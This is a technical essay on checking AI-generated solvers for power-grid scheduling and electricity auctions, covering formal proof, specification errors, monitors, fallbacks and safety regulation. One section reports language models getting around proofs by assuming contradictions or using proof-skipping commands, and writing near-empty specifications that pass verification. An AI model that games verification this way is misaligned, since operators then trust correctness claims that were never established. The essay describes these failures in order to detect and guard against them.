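At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a 300-line generated heuristic would need about 5,700 lines of proof. That was a large project when people wrote every line, but language models can now produce much more. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The verification took 102 days and produced about 725,000 lines on the kernel itself.

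Changing the program adds more verification work. After the seL4 team added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Code evolution changes a program constantly, so it makes sense to evolve the program first and verify only the version chosen for use. Even then, every later round of evolution would require a new proof.

Operators can avoid much of this if the model writes only a scoring rule and engineers verify the program around it. The feasibility proof for the repaired start-cost program holds for any order in which the program considers the units. Engineers could therefore evolve a new ordering rule every week without redoing the proof, provided that each rule always stops and returns a valid order.

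### When the specification is wrong

Language models now write Lean proofs of research-level theorems, and Ganguly and colleagues' prover solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Proving a short program correct is therefore often easier than stating precisely what it must do. A mathematical theorem usually has a precise statement that experts can agree on, but a grid operator's rules may be spread over manuals, data formats and staff experience, and somebody has to turn them into formulas.

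A specification can be nearly empty without anyone noticing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using a published method. On a benchmark of short tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. For the rest, Dafny had proved basic properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Postconditions were missing partly because the example in the prompt had none.

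Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a postcondition that refers to the specification, but 11% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 15% failed on another. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that requires only a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that postcondition. In unit commitment, a postcondition that covers the generating units' limits but omits demand would accept a plan that starts no units.

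Models also sometimes get around the proof. Zhao and colleagues found programs that assumed a contradiction, from which any claim follows, and others that used a command for skipping proof steps. Philipp's system blocks the agents that write the code from editing the specification, and it lists every remaining assumption. But Philipp acknowledges that people can approve and freeze a wrong specification. A proof can also leave out part of the program. For an early version of one checker, the proof covered the calculation but not the printed verdict. With two of its exit commands swapped, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

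Engineers have several ways to find such mistakes:

- They can run the specification on answers that they know to be good or bad. A grid operator could use past schedules, along with copies in which one unit exceeds its limit.
- They can prove that some answer satisfies the specification, and that removing any one requirement would let in wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues did this for some of their hardest tasks.
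- They can ask AI agents to prove that the specification is impossible to satisfy. Ye and colleagues did this for Vero and found several errors that human reviewers had missed.

Such checks are worthwhile even for specifications that experts have tested. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications. But none of these methods reliably finds a constraint that nobody thought to specify, such as a limit that only the staff of one power station know about.

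### Comparing a new formulation with a trusted one

The specification is easier to validate if the operator already has a correct formulation of the problem and only wants a faster one. The old formulation then serves as the reference.

The simplest test is to solve both formulations on the same instance and compare the optimal costs. This rejects a correct formulation that merely measures costs in different units, as Zhai, Lawless and colleagues (2025) point out in *EquivaMap*. It can also accept a wrong one. For example, the false rule from an earlier section, that at most two of the three units ever run, still gives the right cost at 100 MW. In EquivaMap, a language model works out how to translate plans between the two formulations. The system then solves the new formulation, translates its plan into the old one and checks that the plan is feasible and optimal there. This handles different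 units of cost, but it still tests only one instance at a time.

Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, replace the test with a Lean proof that covers every instance. The proof needs a translation $F$ from old plans to new ones and a translation $G$ from new plans to old ones. Both must turn feasible plans into feasible plans. The costs must also satisfy

$$c'(F(x)) = h(c(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c'(y) = h(c(G(y)))$$

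for every old plan $x$ and new plan $y$, where $c$ and $c'$ are the old and new costs and $h$ is a strictly increasing function, such as a change of currency.

Together these conditions ensure that an optimal new plan $y$ translates into an optimal old one. If some old plan $x$ were cheaper than $G(y)$, then $F(x)$ would be cheaper than $y$, so $y$ wouldn't have been optimal. The false rule about two units fails these conditions at 150 MW, where the old formulation has a feasible plan but the new one has none for $F$ to map it to.

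In FLARE, Claude Opus 5 translates both formulations into Lean and tries to write the proof. Robbins and colleagues tested it on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of them invalid. FLARE judged all 54 correctly, while comparing costs accepted seven of the invalid pairs and EquivaMap accepted five. A run took about seven minutes and cost $1.18 on average. When asked for a judgement without a proof, the model was also right every time, at a cost of about 5 cents, but that judgement comes with no guarantee.

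FLARE also found mistakes in published work. Five extra constraints that language models had proposed to speed up solvers were invalid, and four reformulations were wrong or relied on unstated assumptions. One of the constraints, for the travelling salesman problem, forbids any round trip of three cities that includes the starting city. That is harmless with four or more cities, but with three it rules out the only possible tour.

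FLARE can reject useful changes because its conditions apply to all feasible plans, not just the optimal ones. For the three original units, requiring at most two to run whenever demand is 140 MW or less is safe. But at 140 MW, this leaves only one plan, which runs A and B at full output and costs 4,700. The old formulation also allows more expensive plans, and no strictly increasing $h$ can give them all the same new cost, so FLARE rejects the change.

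A failed proof attempt is also inconclusive, because the model may have missed a proof that exists. The test problems came from academic benchmarks, and Robbins and colleagues have not yet tried large industrial formulations. The guarantee depends on a faithful translation into Lean, although a specialist who reviewed all 109 formulations in their dataset line by line found no errors. A newer system, *RPX* (2026), is designed to certify reformulations by AI agents at larger scale.

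FLARE's proof covers the formulation but not the solver that runs it, so the operator would still need certificates for individual answers. Someone who knows the grid also has to write or approve the reference formulation, because FLARE would preserve any mistake in it.

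## What can monitoring and fallback do without a proof?

An operator who can't prove a solver correct can still time it, check its answers and keep a simpler procedure ready to take over. This works well against late answers and against invalid ones that a checker recognises, provided the switch happens early enough for the fallback to finish. It doesn't protect against a fault that nobody designed the monitor to detect.

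### Europe's day-ahead auction

Euphemia, the solver that clears Europe's day-ahead electricity market, is a good case to study because its operators need a valid answer by a deadline every day from a program whose running time varies with the instance. Operators of generated solvers have the same problem. However, people wrote Euphemia, so its record doesn't show how often generated solvers fail.

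Around noon, power exchanges collect orders to buy and sell electricity for the next day. Euphemia decides which orders to accept, at what prices, and how much power flows between countries. It tries to maximise the economic surplus, roughly the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what sellers asked. The problem is combinatorial because many orders are all-or-nothing. For example, the owner of a power station that has to run for six hours can offer those hours as one block. The *CACM Annual Report 2025* from the NEMO Committee, which represents the exchanges, gives a traded volume of 1,900 TWh for 2025 and an average surplus of 11.8 billion euros per auction.

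On 30 September 2025 the auction switched from mainly hourly to quarter-hour trading, which makes the problem much larger. The exchanges raised the time allowed for the calculation from 17 to 30 minutes. They monitor the time to first solution, meaning how long Euphemia takes to find any valid answer. According to HUPX's *Corrective Measures* (2025), a notice from the Hungarian exchange, a review starts in either of two cases:

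- The time exceeds 85% of the allowance (25.5 minutes) on three of the last seven days.
- It exceeds 150% of the allowance (45 minutes) on two of the last seven days.

The second case is possible because a calculation can continue past the 30 minutes, until the exchanges have to start the fallback.

Technical staff begin the review on the next working day, and a steering committee of exchanges and grid operators decides what to do. They would first try changing settings that traders never see. If that failed, they could apply one of three corrective measures:

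- They could cut the use of complex orders to the highest level they have tested.
- They could ban linked blocks, which depend on one another, and exclusive groups, from which Euphemia may accept only one order.
- They could drop the limits on how quickly flows may change on certain direct-current lines.

All three measures simplify the problem rather than improve the solver. Traders object strongly to the ban because they use these orders to describe what their power stations can physically do. The NEMO Committee's *Market Coupling Consultative Group Webinar Q&A* (2026) replies that no other measure identified so far would restore performance in a severe slowdown. Each measure can last no more than eight months. It also needs a week's notice, so it can only prevent failures that are at least a week away.

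The same-day fallback is to clear markets separately, which the industry calls decoupling. If one exchange can't deliver its orders in time, the others go ahead without it. This happened to the Greek exchange on 28 October 2023. *Update on SDAC SIDC*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that the exchange missed the 13:05 deadline and that the rest of Europe had a confirmed result at 14:05. Fifteen minutes later, a full decoupling would have left every market without a common result. A separate auction sold the capacity of the lines from Greece to Italy and Bulgaria.

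### How Euphemia has performed

The time to first solution has stayed well within the limits. A chart in ENTSO-E's *Update on SDAC & SIDC* (2025) shows no day above 20 minutes between the switch and 18 November 2025. The exchanges also simulated 362 auctions with the orders and network they expected for 2026. The average time was 8 minutes 46 seconds, according to the NEMO Committee's *Market Coupling Consultative Group Webinar* (2025), and one auction took between 30 and 32 minutes. With the load expected in 2028, the average rose to 11 minutes 4 seconds and two auctions exceeded 30 minutes.

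The Market Coupling Steering Committee's *Update on SDAC & SIDC* (2026) lists no critical or major incident in the live day-ahead auction between December 2025 and 10 February 2026. In March 2026, the NEMO Committee said that a full decoupling had never happened, although some past auctions had finished only a few minutes before the full-decoupling deadline.

On 7 October 2025, Euphemia's answer contained small negative volumes, which one exchange's trading system couldn't process. That exchange therefore couldn't tell whether its results were valid. The exchanges took time to check that other markets weren't affected, and warned traders that a full decoupling was possible. Final confirmations arrived a few minutes after the warning. The preliminary results were an hour late.

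Euphemia's supplier explained that negative volumes are rare but can occur within the solver's numerical tolerance. The answer was therefore correct by the solver's standard. The exchange has since changed its system to accept negative volumes within the same tolerance. The time to first solution did not reveal the problem, because Euphemia found its answer on time. The checker for a generated solver should apply the same rules, including tolerances, as the software that receives the answer.

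The delay also kept Spain out of the first intraday auction, in which traders adjust their positions, because Spain's grid operator needs the day-ahead results for a security analysis and couldn't finish it in time. A week later the day-ahead results were only 17 minutes late, but the same analysis ran unusually slowly and finished four minutes after its deadline. ENTSO-E reports that almost every market except Italy and Greece then dropped out of the joint intraday auction. A solver's time limit therefore has to leave enough time for the later steps that depend on its results.

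### A fallback needs testing too

Because a full decoupling has never happened, the operators practise it twice a year. In the November 2025 drill, the separate auctions for cross-border capacity ran, but someone mistakenly erased the test platform's database before the platform had produced the documents that traders needed to use the capacity they had bought. NEMO Committee's *Market Coupling Consultative Group Webinar* (2026) describes the next drill, on 3 June 2026, in which the auction system couldn't publish results for some borders.

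Nobody lost power, and drills are meant to find such faults. But an operator who had relied on this fallback because it was simple and well documented would have been wrong twice. A generated solver that rarely fails makes the problem worse, because the fallback is seldom used and staff get little practice with it.

By 2027 each exchange is also due to generate a test set of orders between 11:00 and 11:30, up to an hour before trading closes, so that it can find some system faults while there is time to repair them. An operator could similarly test a generated solver by running it on a preliminary forecast an hour before the real instance arrives.

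### The Simplex design

Lui Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes a general way to use a program that nobody has verified. The Simplex design has three parts: a complex program that performs well, a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in control. (It has nothing to do with the simplex method for linear programs.)

Sha's introductory example is sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast program first, check whether the list is in order, and run the slow program if it isn't. That check wouldn't detect lost or altered items, so Sha lets the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified routine that can't change the contents. Borg's restriction on Google's generated ranking rule, described earlier, is similar.

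Physical systems need a stricter monitor, because an action can be harmless now and still leave the fallback with an impossible task. Let $x$ be the current state of the system, $a$ the action that the untrusted program proposes, and $w$ anything that might happen next, such as a rise in demand. Let $R$ contain every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. If $f$ gives the next state, the monitor allows the action only if

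$$f(x,a,w)\in R \quad \text{for every } w \text{ that the design covers}$$

The three power station units from the first section illustrate this. Suppose that A and B are running, demand is 60 MW, and B takes two hours to restart, while C can start at once. Running A at 40 MW and B at 20 MW costs 1,400 for the hour. A generated solver returns a plan that switches B off and runs A alone, which costs 1,200. This plan is feasible, and a checker that examines only this hour would accept it.

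Now suppose demand could reach 135 MW in the next hour. With B off, A and C can produce only 130 MW, and no fallback can supply the missing 5 MW. With B still running, A and B can produce 140 MW, so a Simplex monitor would reject the cheaper plan and keep B on.

This design reduces the amount of software that engineers have to trust, but they still have to be right about the monitor, the fallback, the set $R$ and the range of events. If demand jumped to 200 MW, more than all three units can produce, the monitor's guarantee would no longer hold. Working out $R$ is also hard for a large grid. Engineers can use a smaller set that they know to be safe, but the monitor will then reject some good plans.

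### How long may the generated solver run?

For a solver with a deadline, the most important part of the state is the time left. Suppose an operator has 30 minutes, the fallback needs at most 12, and checking an answer takes one minute. If the generated solver stops at minute $t$ and its answer fails the check, the operator still has to run the fallback and check that answer too:

$$t + 1 + 12 + 1 \le 30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \le 16$$

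| Minute | If the generated solver's answer fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated solver starts |
| 16 | The monitor stops it and takes its best answer |
| 17 | The check rejects the answer and the fallback starts |
| 29 | The fallback finishes |
| 30 | The check accepts the fallback's answer |

The monitor has to stop a solver that is still running at minute 17, even if it might be seconds away from an excellent plan, because waiting would use up the fallback's time. The monitor therefore needs its own clock and the power to stop the solver. The solver also shouldn't be able to fill the memory or disk that the fallback needs.

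If a solver finishes early, there is time to try another. For example, if a generated solver finishes in one minute and the check rejects its plan at minute 2, a second solver can run until minute 16 and still leave enough time for the fallback.

The 12 minutes must be the fallback's worst-case time on the instances where the generated solver fails. A fallback that usually takes 12 minutes may take much longer on those unusual days. Euphemia's simulated average time for 2026 was under nine minutes, but one auction took more than 30. If Euphemia were the fallback and the limit were 30 minutes, there would be no safe time to run another solver first.

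Running both programs at once avoids this problem. If the fallback has its own computers and starts at minute 0, its answer is ready and checked by minute 13. The generated solver can then continue until minute 29, and if it fails, the operator can use the fallback's answer. This gains 13 minutes of search but requires some extra hardware, which is probably worthwhile for a daily grid plan. It may not be practical for a data centre scheduler that makes thousands of decisions a second.

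### Running alongside the old solver

An operator who already has a solver can introduce a generated one in stages. At first, the new solver runs every day but nobody uses its plans. Next, the operator uses the new solver's plan only if it passes the check and costs less than the old solver's plan. In the last stage, the new solver runs first and the old one becomes the fallback.

The middle stage is the most attractive because the operator never pays more than under the old solver, as long as the cost calculation is right. But the possible gain is small when the old solver is exact and has proved a gap of 0.1%. The new solver is most valuable on days when the old one fails to finish, but then there is nothing to compare its answer with.

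European operators already use parallel runs for market changes. Regulations required them to run a new method for calculating cross-border capacity alongside the old one for at least a month before putting it into service. The new method went live on 10 June 2026, according to the *MC/NEMO Announcement* (2026) from TGE, the Polish exchange. For the same project, the operators asked for at least three months of real market data to compare two versions of Euphemia.

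Such runs find common faults but give little evidence about rare ones. By the rule from an earlier section, 30 days without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and 90 days with a rate of up to about 3%. After the switch to quarter-hour trading, operators could return to the old system during a one-week trial, which ended on 6 October 2025. The negative volumes caused the delay the next day. ENTSO-E doesn't blame the switch for them, but the timing shows how easily a rare event can fall outside a short trial.

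Some systems also allow a gradual release. A data centre could let a new rule schedule 1% of its machines, then 10%, and stop if waste increases. An electricity auction can't do this, because all the orders in a market affect the same prices.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Generated solvers can fail on instances unlike those used to develop them, so a monitor should also check the input. The simplest alarm goes off when any input value lies outside the range covered by the tests. It would have caught the demand of 55 MW in the previous section if all the tests had used 70 MW or more.

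A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A better alarm measures the distance from today's instance to the nearest tested one:

$$d(x)=\min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j-x_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

where $x_j$ is today's value of feature $j$, $x_{ij}$ is its value in test instance $i$, and $\sigma_j$ is how much the feature typically varies. Suppose the tests covered a day with 150 MW of demand and 40 MW of wind power, and another with 90 MW of demand and 10 MW of wind. Today has 150 MW of demand and only 10 MW of wind. Both values are familiar, but if demand typically varies by 20 MW and wind by 10, today is 3 units from each tested day. An alarm set at 2 would go off.

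The operator can set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary days trigger the alarm, and would then use the fallback unnecessarily three or four times a year. An alarm at minute 0 is much more useful than a rejection at minute 17, because the fallback has the whole half hour to run.

Alarms of this kind cannot detect a fault surrounded by familiar inputs. For example, the start-cost heuristic for the three units wastes the most money just below 110 MW, but a demand of 108 MW would not trigger an alarm if the tests included 100 and 115 MW.

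Unusual outputs can also trigger an alarm. On 13 February 2026, Corsica's day-ahead price fell to the lowest permitted level and rose above 70% of the highest permitted level in different quarter-hours of the same hour (NEMO Committee, 2026). Under the exchanges' rules, this started a 30-day monitoring period, which ended without a repeat. The exchanges use this rule to decide whether the price limits need to change, but an operator could use a similar one to send a generated solver's most unusual plans to a person for review.

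Monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. On 2 December 2025, the platform for continuous intraday trading stopped for 70 minutes because its storage was full. The monitoring sent no alert because it was misconfigured, according to the Market Coupling Steering Committee. Operators can guard against this by regularly giving the monitor a plan they know to be bad and checking that it sends an alert.

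### What a person can add

A person can't review a plan with 48,000 outputs in the minute before a deadline, which limits human override as a safeguard. People are more useful when they have a simple choice between prepared options, such as starting the fallback now or allowing one more attempt. They can also know things that no data file contains, for example that a storm has just damaged a line.

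On 7 October, people had to judge whether a strange answer was harmless, and that took up much of the hour's delay. It would make sense to let any operator on duty switch to the fallback without asking permission, but to require more than one person to approve a plan that the checker has rejected. Otherwise, a tired operator with three minutes left would be tempted to assume that the checker is wrong.

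### Do several generated solvers fail independently?

Evidence from people and from language models suggests that the failures of generated solvers are far from independent, so running several solvers probably gives less protection than independence would imply. If failures were independent, three solvers that each fail on 1% of instances would all fail together only once in a million instances.

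Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar data justify launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight versions failed on two of them.

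Their counts also show how much a majority vote among three versions would have helped:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 700 |
| At least two of three versions, as observed | 37 |
| At least two of three versions, if failures were independent | 1 |

The vote would have been worthwhile, since it cut failures by a factor of 19. An engineer who assumed independent failures would have expected a factor of more than 600. The programmers had often made different mistakes, but some inputs were harder to handle correctly.

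Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study didn't cover solver code, and its models are now old. But Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in solvers when models from three companies all failed on the coin puzzle described earlier.

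A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of three solvers fails on a share $p$ of instances, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures has a cause common to all three, such as an ambiguous sentence in the problem description. The chance that all three fail is roughly

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3$$

With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at only 10%, the chance that all three solvers fail together is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. Nearly all of that chance comes from the first term, so adding more solvers of the same kind would hardly help.

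Running several solvers is most useful when a checker chooses between their plans, because one good plan is then enough, as it was with Semmelrock and colleagues' four programs for combined configuration. A vote that no plan exists is much weaker evidence, because there is no plan to check and all the solvers may have added the same false constraint. An operator also shouldn't ask one language model to write the solver, the monitor and the fallback from one description, since all three may then contain the same mistake.

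### What monitoring can't detect

A feasible but expensive plan can pass every test in this section. The start-cost heuristic's plan for 100 MW costs 20% more than the optimum, but it arrives immediately, satisfies all the constraints and comes from an ordinary input. Past costs are little help, because fuel prices and demand change every day and a steady loss of a few percent would look like normal market variation. To detect the excess cost, the operator needs a lower bound or a better plan for comparison.

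That comparison doesn't have to meet the deadline, so an operator could run an exact solver overnight on a sample of past instances. Checking one day in ten would soon reveal a constant loss, but it would be slow to find rare ones. If the solver produced a very expensive plan on one day in a hundred, the sample would include such a day only about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

A constraint missing from both the solver and the monitor is more dangerous. Suppose the line from unit A can carry only 70 MW and neither program includes that limit. The plan that runs A at 80 MW and B at 20 MW then passes the check and costs 3,500. The cheapest plan within that limit runs A at 70 MW and B at 30 MW and costs 3,600. The monitor would approve the overload every day, and the lower cost would look like an improvement. Parallel running would reveal the mistake only if the old solver included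 the limit and somebody asked why its plans cost more. Otherwise the first warning would have to come from a meter on the line.

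## Which deployments call for formal verification?

Formal verification of the whole solver makes the most sense where a wrong answer could injure people and nothing else could catch it in time. In most other deployments, checking each answer gives more protection for less work. The main safety standards are consistent with this view, since they recommend or accept formal proof for the most dangerous functions but don't require it.

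### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which concerns equipment that must work correctly to protect people, such as an emergency shutdown system. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. According to *IEC 61508*, a guide from the testing-tool maker LDRA, the level determines how much work they must do on the software.

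For functions that operate continuously, each level also limits how often the function may fail dangerously. The last column shows how long a function would have to run without failing for testing alone to demonstrate that it meets this limit, according to the 3/n rule from the section on testing.

| Level | Limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free running time needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
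| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

Testing alone can rarely demonstrate such limits, so the standards also cover how engineers design and analyse the software, including by formal proof. An old lecture slide, *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, lists formal proof as "highly recommended" for SIL 4 modules in IEC 1508, an earlier name for the standard. A newer IEC supplement (2024) covers formal specifications of safety requirements and software designs.

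The European railway standard, EN 50716, is more detailed. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of that standard, covers software for signalling and trains. It adds a Basic Integrity level below SIL 1 and ranks techniques for each level:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a program | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
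| Static analysis of a program | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Testing a program by running it | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Formal proof of configuration data | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended |
| Functional testing of configuration data | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| AI and machine learning in the software's architecture | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

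A supplier can leave out a "highly recommended" technique by recording the reasons for using an alternative, and doesn't need to record reasons when using an approved combination of techniques. At SIL 3 and 4, one approved combination consists of formal proof, testing, and a measure of how much of the code the tests cover. Another replaces the proof with static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The assessor has to accept either combination if the supplier applied it correctly. Testing is mandatory at these levels, even if the supplier has proved the program correct.

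Aviation regulators accept formal proof as an option. The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, but not the only one. The European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, also recognises DO-333, a supplement on formal methods. DO-333 covers ground-based air traffic systems too, so it could matter for a generated solver that sequences aircraft.

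Under DO-333, developers can replace some tests with proofs. Additional objectives apply when proofs replace unit tests. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, reports that formal verification combined with reviews can meet these objectives, and cites experience at Airbus and Dassault Aviation. Companies may still need help replacing tests with proofs. NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce *DO-333 Case Studies* because it expected that DO-333 alone would not be enough guidance.

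### How a language model counts as a tool

CENELEC sorts software tools into three classes by the harm they can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the executable code or its data. A T2 tool helps to test or verify the code, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the code or data. IEC 61508 has the same classes, and *IEC 61508 Annex-A mapping (positioning, not certification)* describes T3 tools as those that can insert errors into the executable.

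A language model looks like a T3 tool if it writes the solver, and like a T2 tool if it only writes tests for a solver that people wrote. For a T3 tool at SIL 1 to 4, CENELEC requires evidence either that the output meets its specification or that the supplier will detect failures in the output.

Some of the usual evidence is hard to provide for language models. The safety testing company UL (2024) lists options including an extensive history of successful use, built-in error detection, and development of the tool under a safety standard. Language models change every few months, and CENELEC requires suppliers to justify each new version of a T3 tool. CENELEC also requires a specification or manual that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one for a general-purpose language model.

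Verifying a generated solver is much more practical than verifying the language model that wrote it. CENELEC allows a supplier who replaces manual work with a tool to verify the result in the same way as manual work. For example, a supplier can use an untrusted compiler if tests and analyses show that the compiled code is correct, but has to repeat them after compiling again. By the same reasoning, a supplier could verify one fixed version of a generated solver and use that version.

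Aviation has a similar rule in DO-178C, which requires a tool to be qualified separately only if developers use it to skip or automate a required step without verifying its output. If developers review and test a language model's code as thoroughly as their own, they don't have to qualify the model.

The railway standard's warning against AI applies only partly to generated code. CENELEC is mainly concerned with trained software whose structure engineers can't inspect. A generated program is ordinary source code that they can read, analyse and prove correct. However, two of the problems CENELEC lists do apply to code evolution. The training instances may leave out situations that occur in service, and the program may have learned the wrong function.

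In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to its *Railway Applications* that would clarify this. It states that the table containing the warning doesn't directly apply to producing source code or configuration data, or to support tools in general. It also advises suppliers to record the versions of models and data sets, and suggests they keep local copies so that they can reproduce the results. The amendment would not add technical requirements and is planned for publication in April 2027.

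If a language model kept rewriting the solver after deployment, the warning against AI could apply to the model itself, because CENELEC treats a tool that helps perform the system's functions at that stage as part of the software.

### Is a generated program an "AI system"?

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI systems. One entry on its high-risk list covers systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for this entry are due to apply from 2 December 2027. The entry doesn't list railways, which have their own European safety law.

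A generated solver falls under the entry only if it is both an AI system and a safety component. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions. The system doesn't have to adapt after deployment, so a fixed program can qualify.

The Act's introduction excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of an AI system. Read literally, this exclusion doesn't cover a solver written by a language model. But the solver must still "infer" to count as an AI system.

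The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) support arguments both for and against counting an evolved rule as an AI system. The argument in favour is that the definition covers the building of a system as well as its use, and an element of the definition may be present in only one of these phases. Inference includes deriving an algorithm from data, and a rule that evolved by scoring well on recorded workloads was arguably derived this way. The exemption for basic data processing wouldn't apply, because it requires that no learning, reasoning or modelling took place at any stage.

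The guidelines, however, exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, even if they use learned heuristics or search strategies. One example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. The guidelines also exclude classical heuristics that apply predefined rules, such as those in a traditional chess program. One can also argue that the language model did all the inferring and the solver is only its output, since otherwise two identical programs could have different legal status depending on whether a person or a model wrote them.

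A generated heuristic that gives an exact solver a good starting plan fits the optimisation exclusion well, but a generated program that replaces the solver fits it less well. The exclusion is about improving computational performance, and the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system qualifies.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent either. They list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, which could cover many human-written solvers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* similarly points out that the guidelines exclude systems for improving optimisation but also give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

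For many solvers, it may matter more whether they are safety components. The Act's introduction describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in data centres. A unit commitment solver is nearly the opposite, because a grid can't run without a schedule and has separate systems for protection. A program that chose which districts to disconnect to prevent a blackout would be a stronger candidate.

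Even a high-risk classification wouldn't require formal verification. The duties that come with it include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. A proof could be useful evidence of robustness, but a developer could offer other evidence.

### Grid rules and official guidance

The mandatory US reliability rules, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), concern the condition of the grid more than the origin of the software. NERC's standard TOP-002 requires transmission operators to analyse whether the next day's plans would exceed the system's operating limits. TOP-001 requires them to assess actual conditions at least every 30 minutes. BAL-002 generally gives operators 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after the sudden loss of a large power station.

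These rules amount to checks on the solver's output. An operator could comply while using a generated solver that has no proof of correctness, as long as the resulting plans passed the analysis and the grid stayed within its limits. But a schedule that cost 5% more than the optimal one could also pass, because the reliability standards don't set a maximum optimality gap.

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that control physical equipment. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This advice is mainly about models that run in the plant. If a language model wrote a solver but has no role in operating it, the solver makes the decisions.

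Several of CISA's recommendations still suit generated solvers. Operators should first consider whether an established tool already meets their needs, as one usually does for unit commitment. They should test the new system on separate equipment, set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, and limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. CISA also advises operators to demand details of any AI features from their vendors. For a generated solver, operators could reasonably ask which parts of the code a language model wrote and who verified them.

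### Seven questions about the consequences

An operator deciding what evidence to demand can start from what happens if the solver is wrong. The rules instead classify programs partly by industry and partly by how they were made.

| Question | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|
| Can a wrong answer cause physical harm? | If not, testing and monitoring are usually enough. If so, check every answer. |
| Can the operator undo it? | If so, measuring the results afterwards may be enough. If not, check before acting. |
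| Is there time to check it? | If so, use a checker, with certificates where needed. If not, prove the program or the code around it. |
| Does an independent protection system stand behind it? | If so, put the strongest proof into the protection system. |
| Is a timely fallback available? | If not, prove that the solver always returns a valid answer on time. |
| Can outsiders shape the inputs? | If so, check each answer and demand certificates or a proven limit on the worst case. |
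| Does a poor but valid answer deny someone an essential resource? | If so, demand a certificate of optimality or check the answer against a published priority rule. |

Suppose a large power station fails and a program has 200 milliseconds to choose which districts to disconnect. A checker could examine the program's answer in one millisecond, but if it rejected the answer, the program might not have time to compute another. The operator could prove that the program always returns a valid choice in time, but it would probably be easier to fall back on a list of districts that engineers had checked in advance. Proof of the whole program becomes necessary only if no prepared list could cover all the likely failures, or if using the list would disconnect far too many people.

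An independent protection system can reduce the risk enormously. Suppose a solver runs once a day and returns a dangerous answer once in 1,000 runs. The checker misses 1 in 100 of these, and the protection system fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of those that remain. If all these failures are independent, the expected number of accidents per year is

$$365 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0000037$$

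or about one in 274,000 years. But now suppose that one in ten of the answers the checker misses comes from an error in a data file that the protection system also uses. The protection system would miss those too, and the rate would rise to about one accident in 2,700 years. Making the solver ten times more reliable would recover only a tenth of the lost safety. Giving the protection system its own data would recover nearly all of it.

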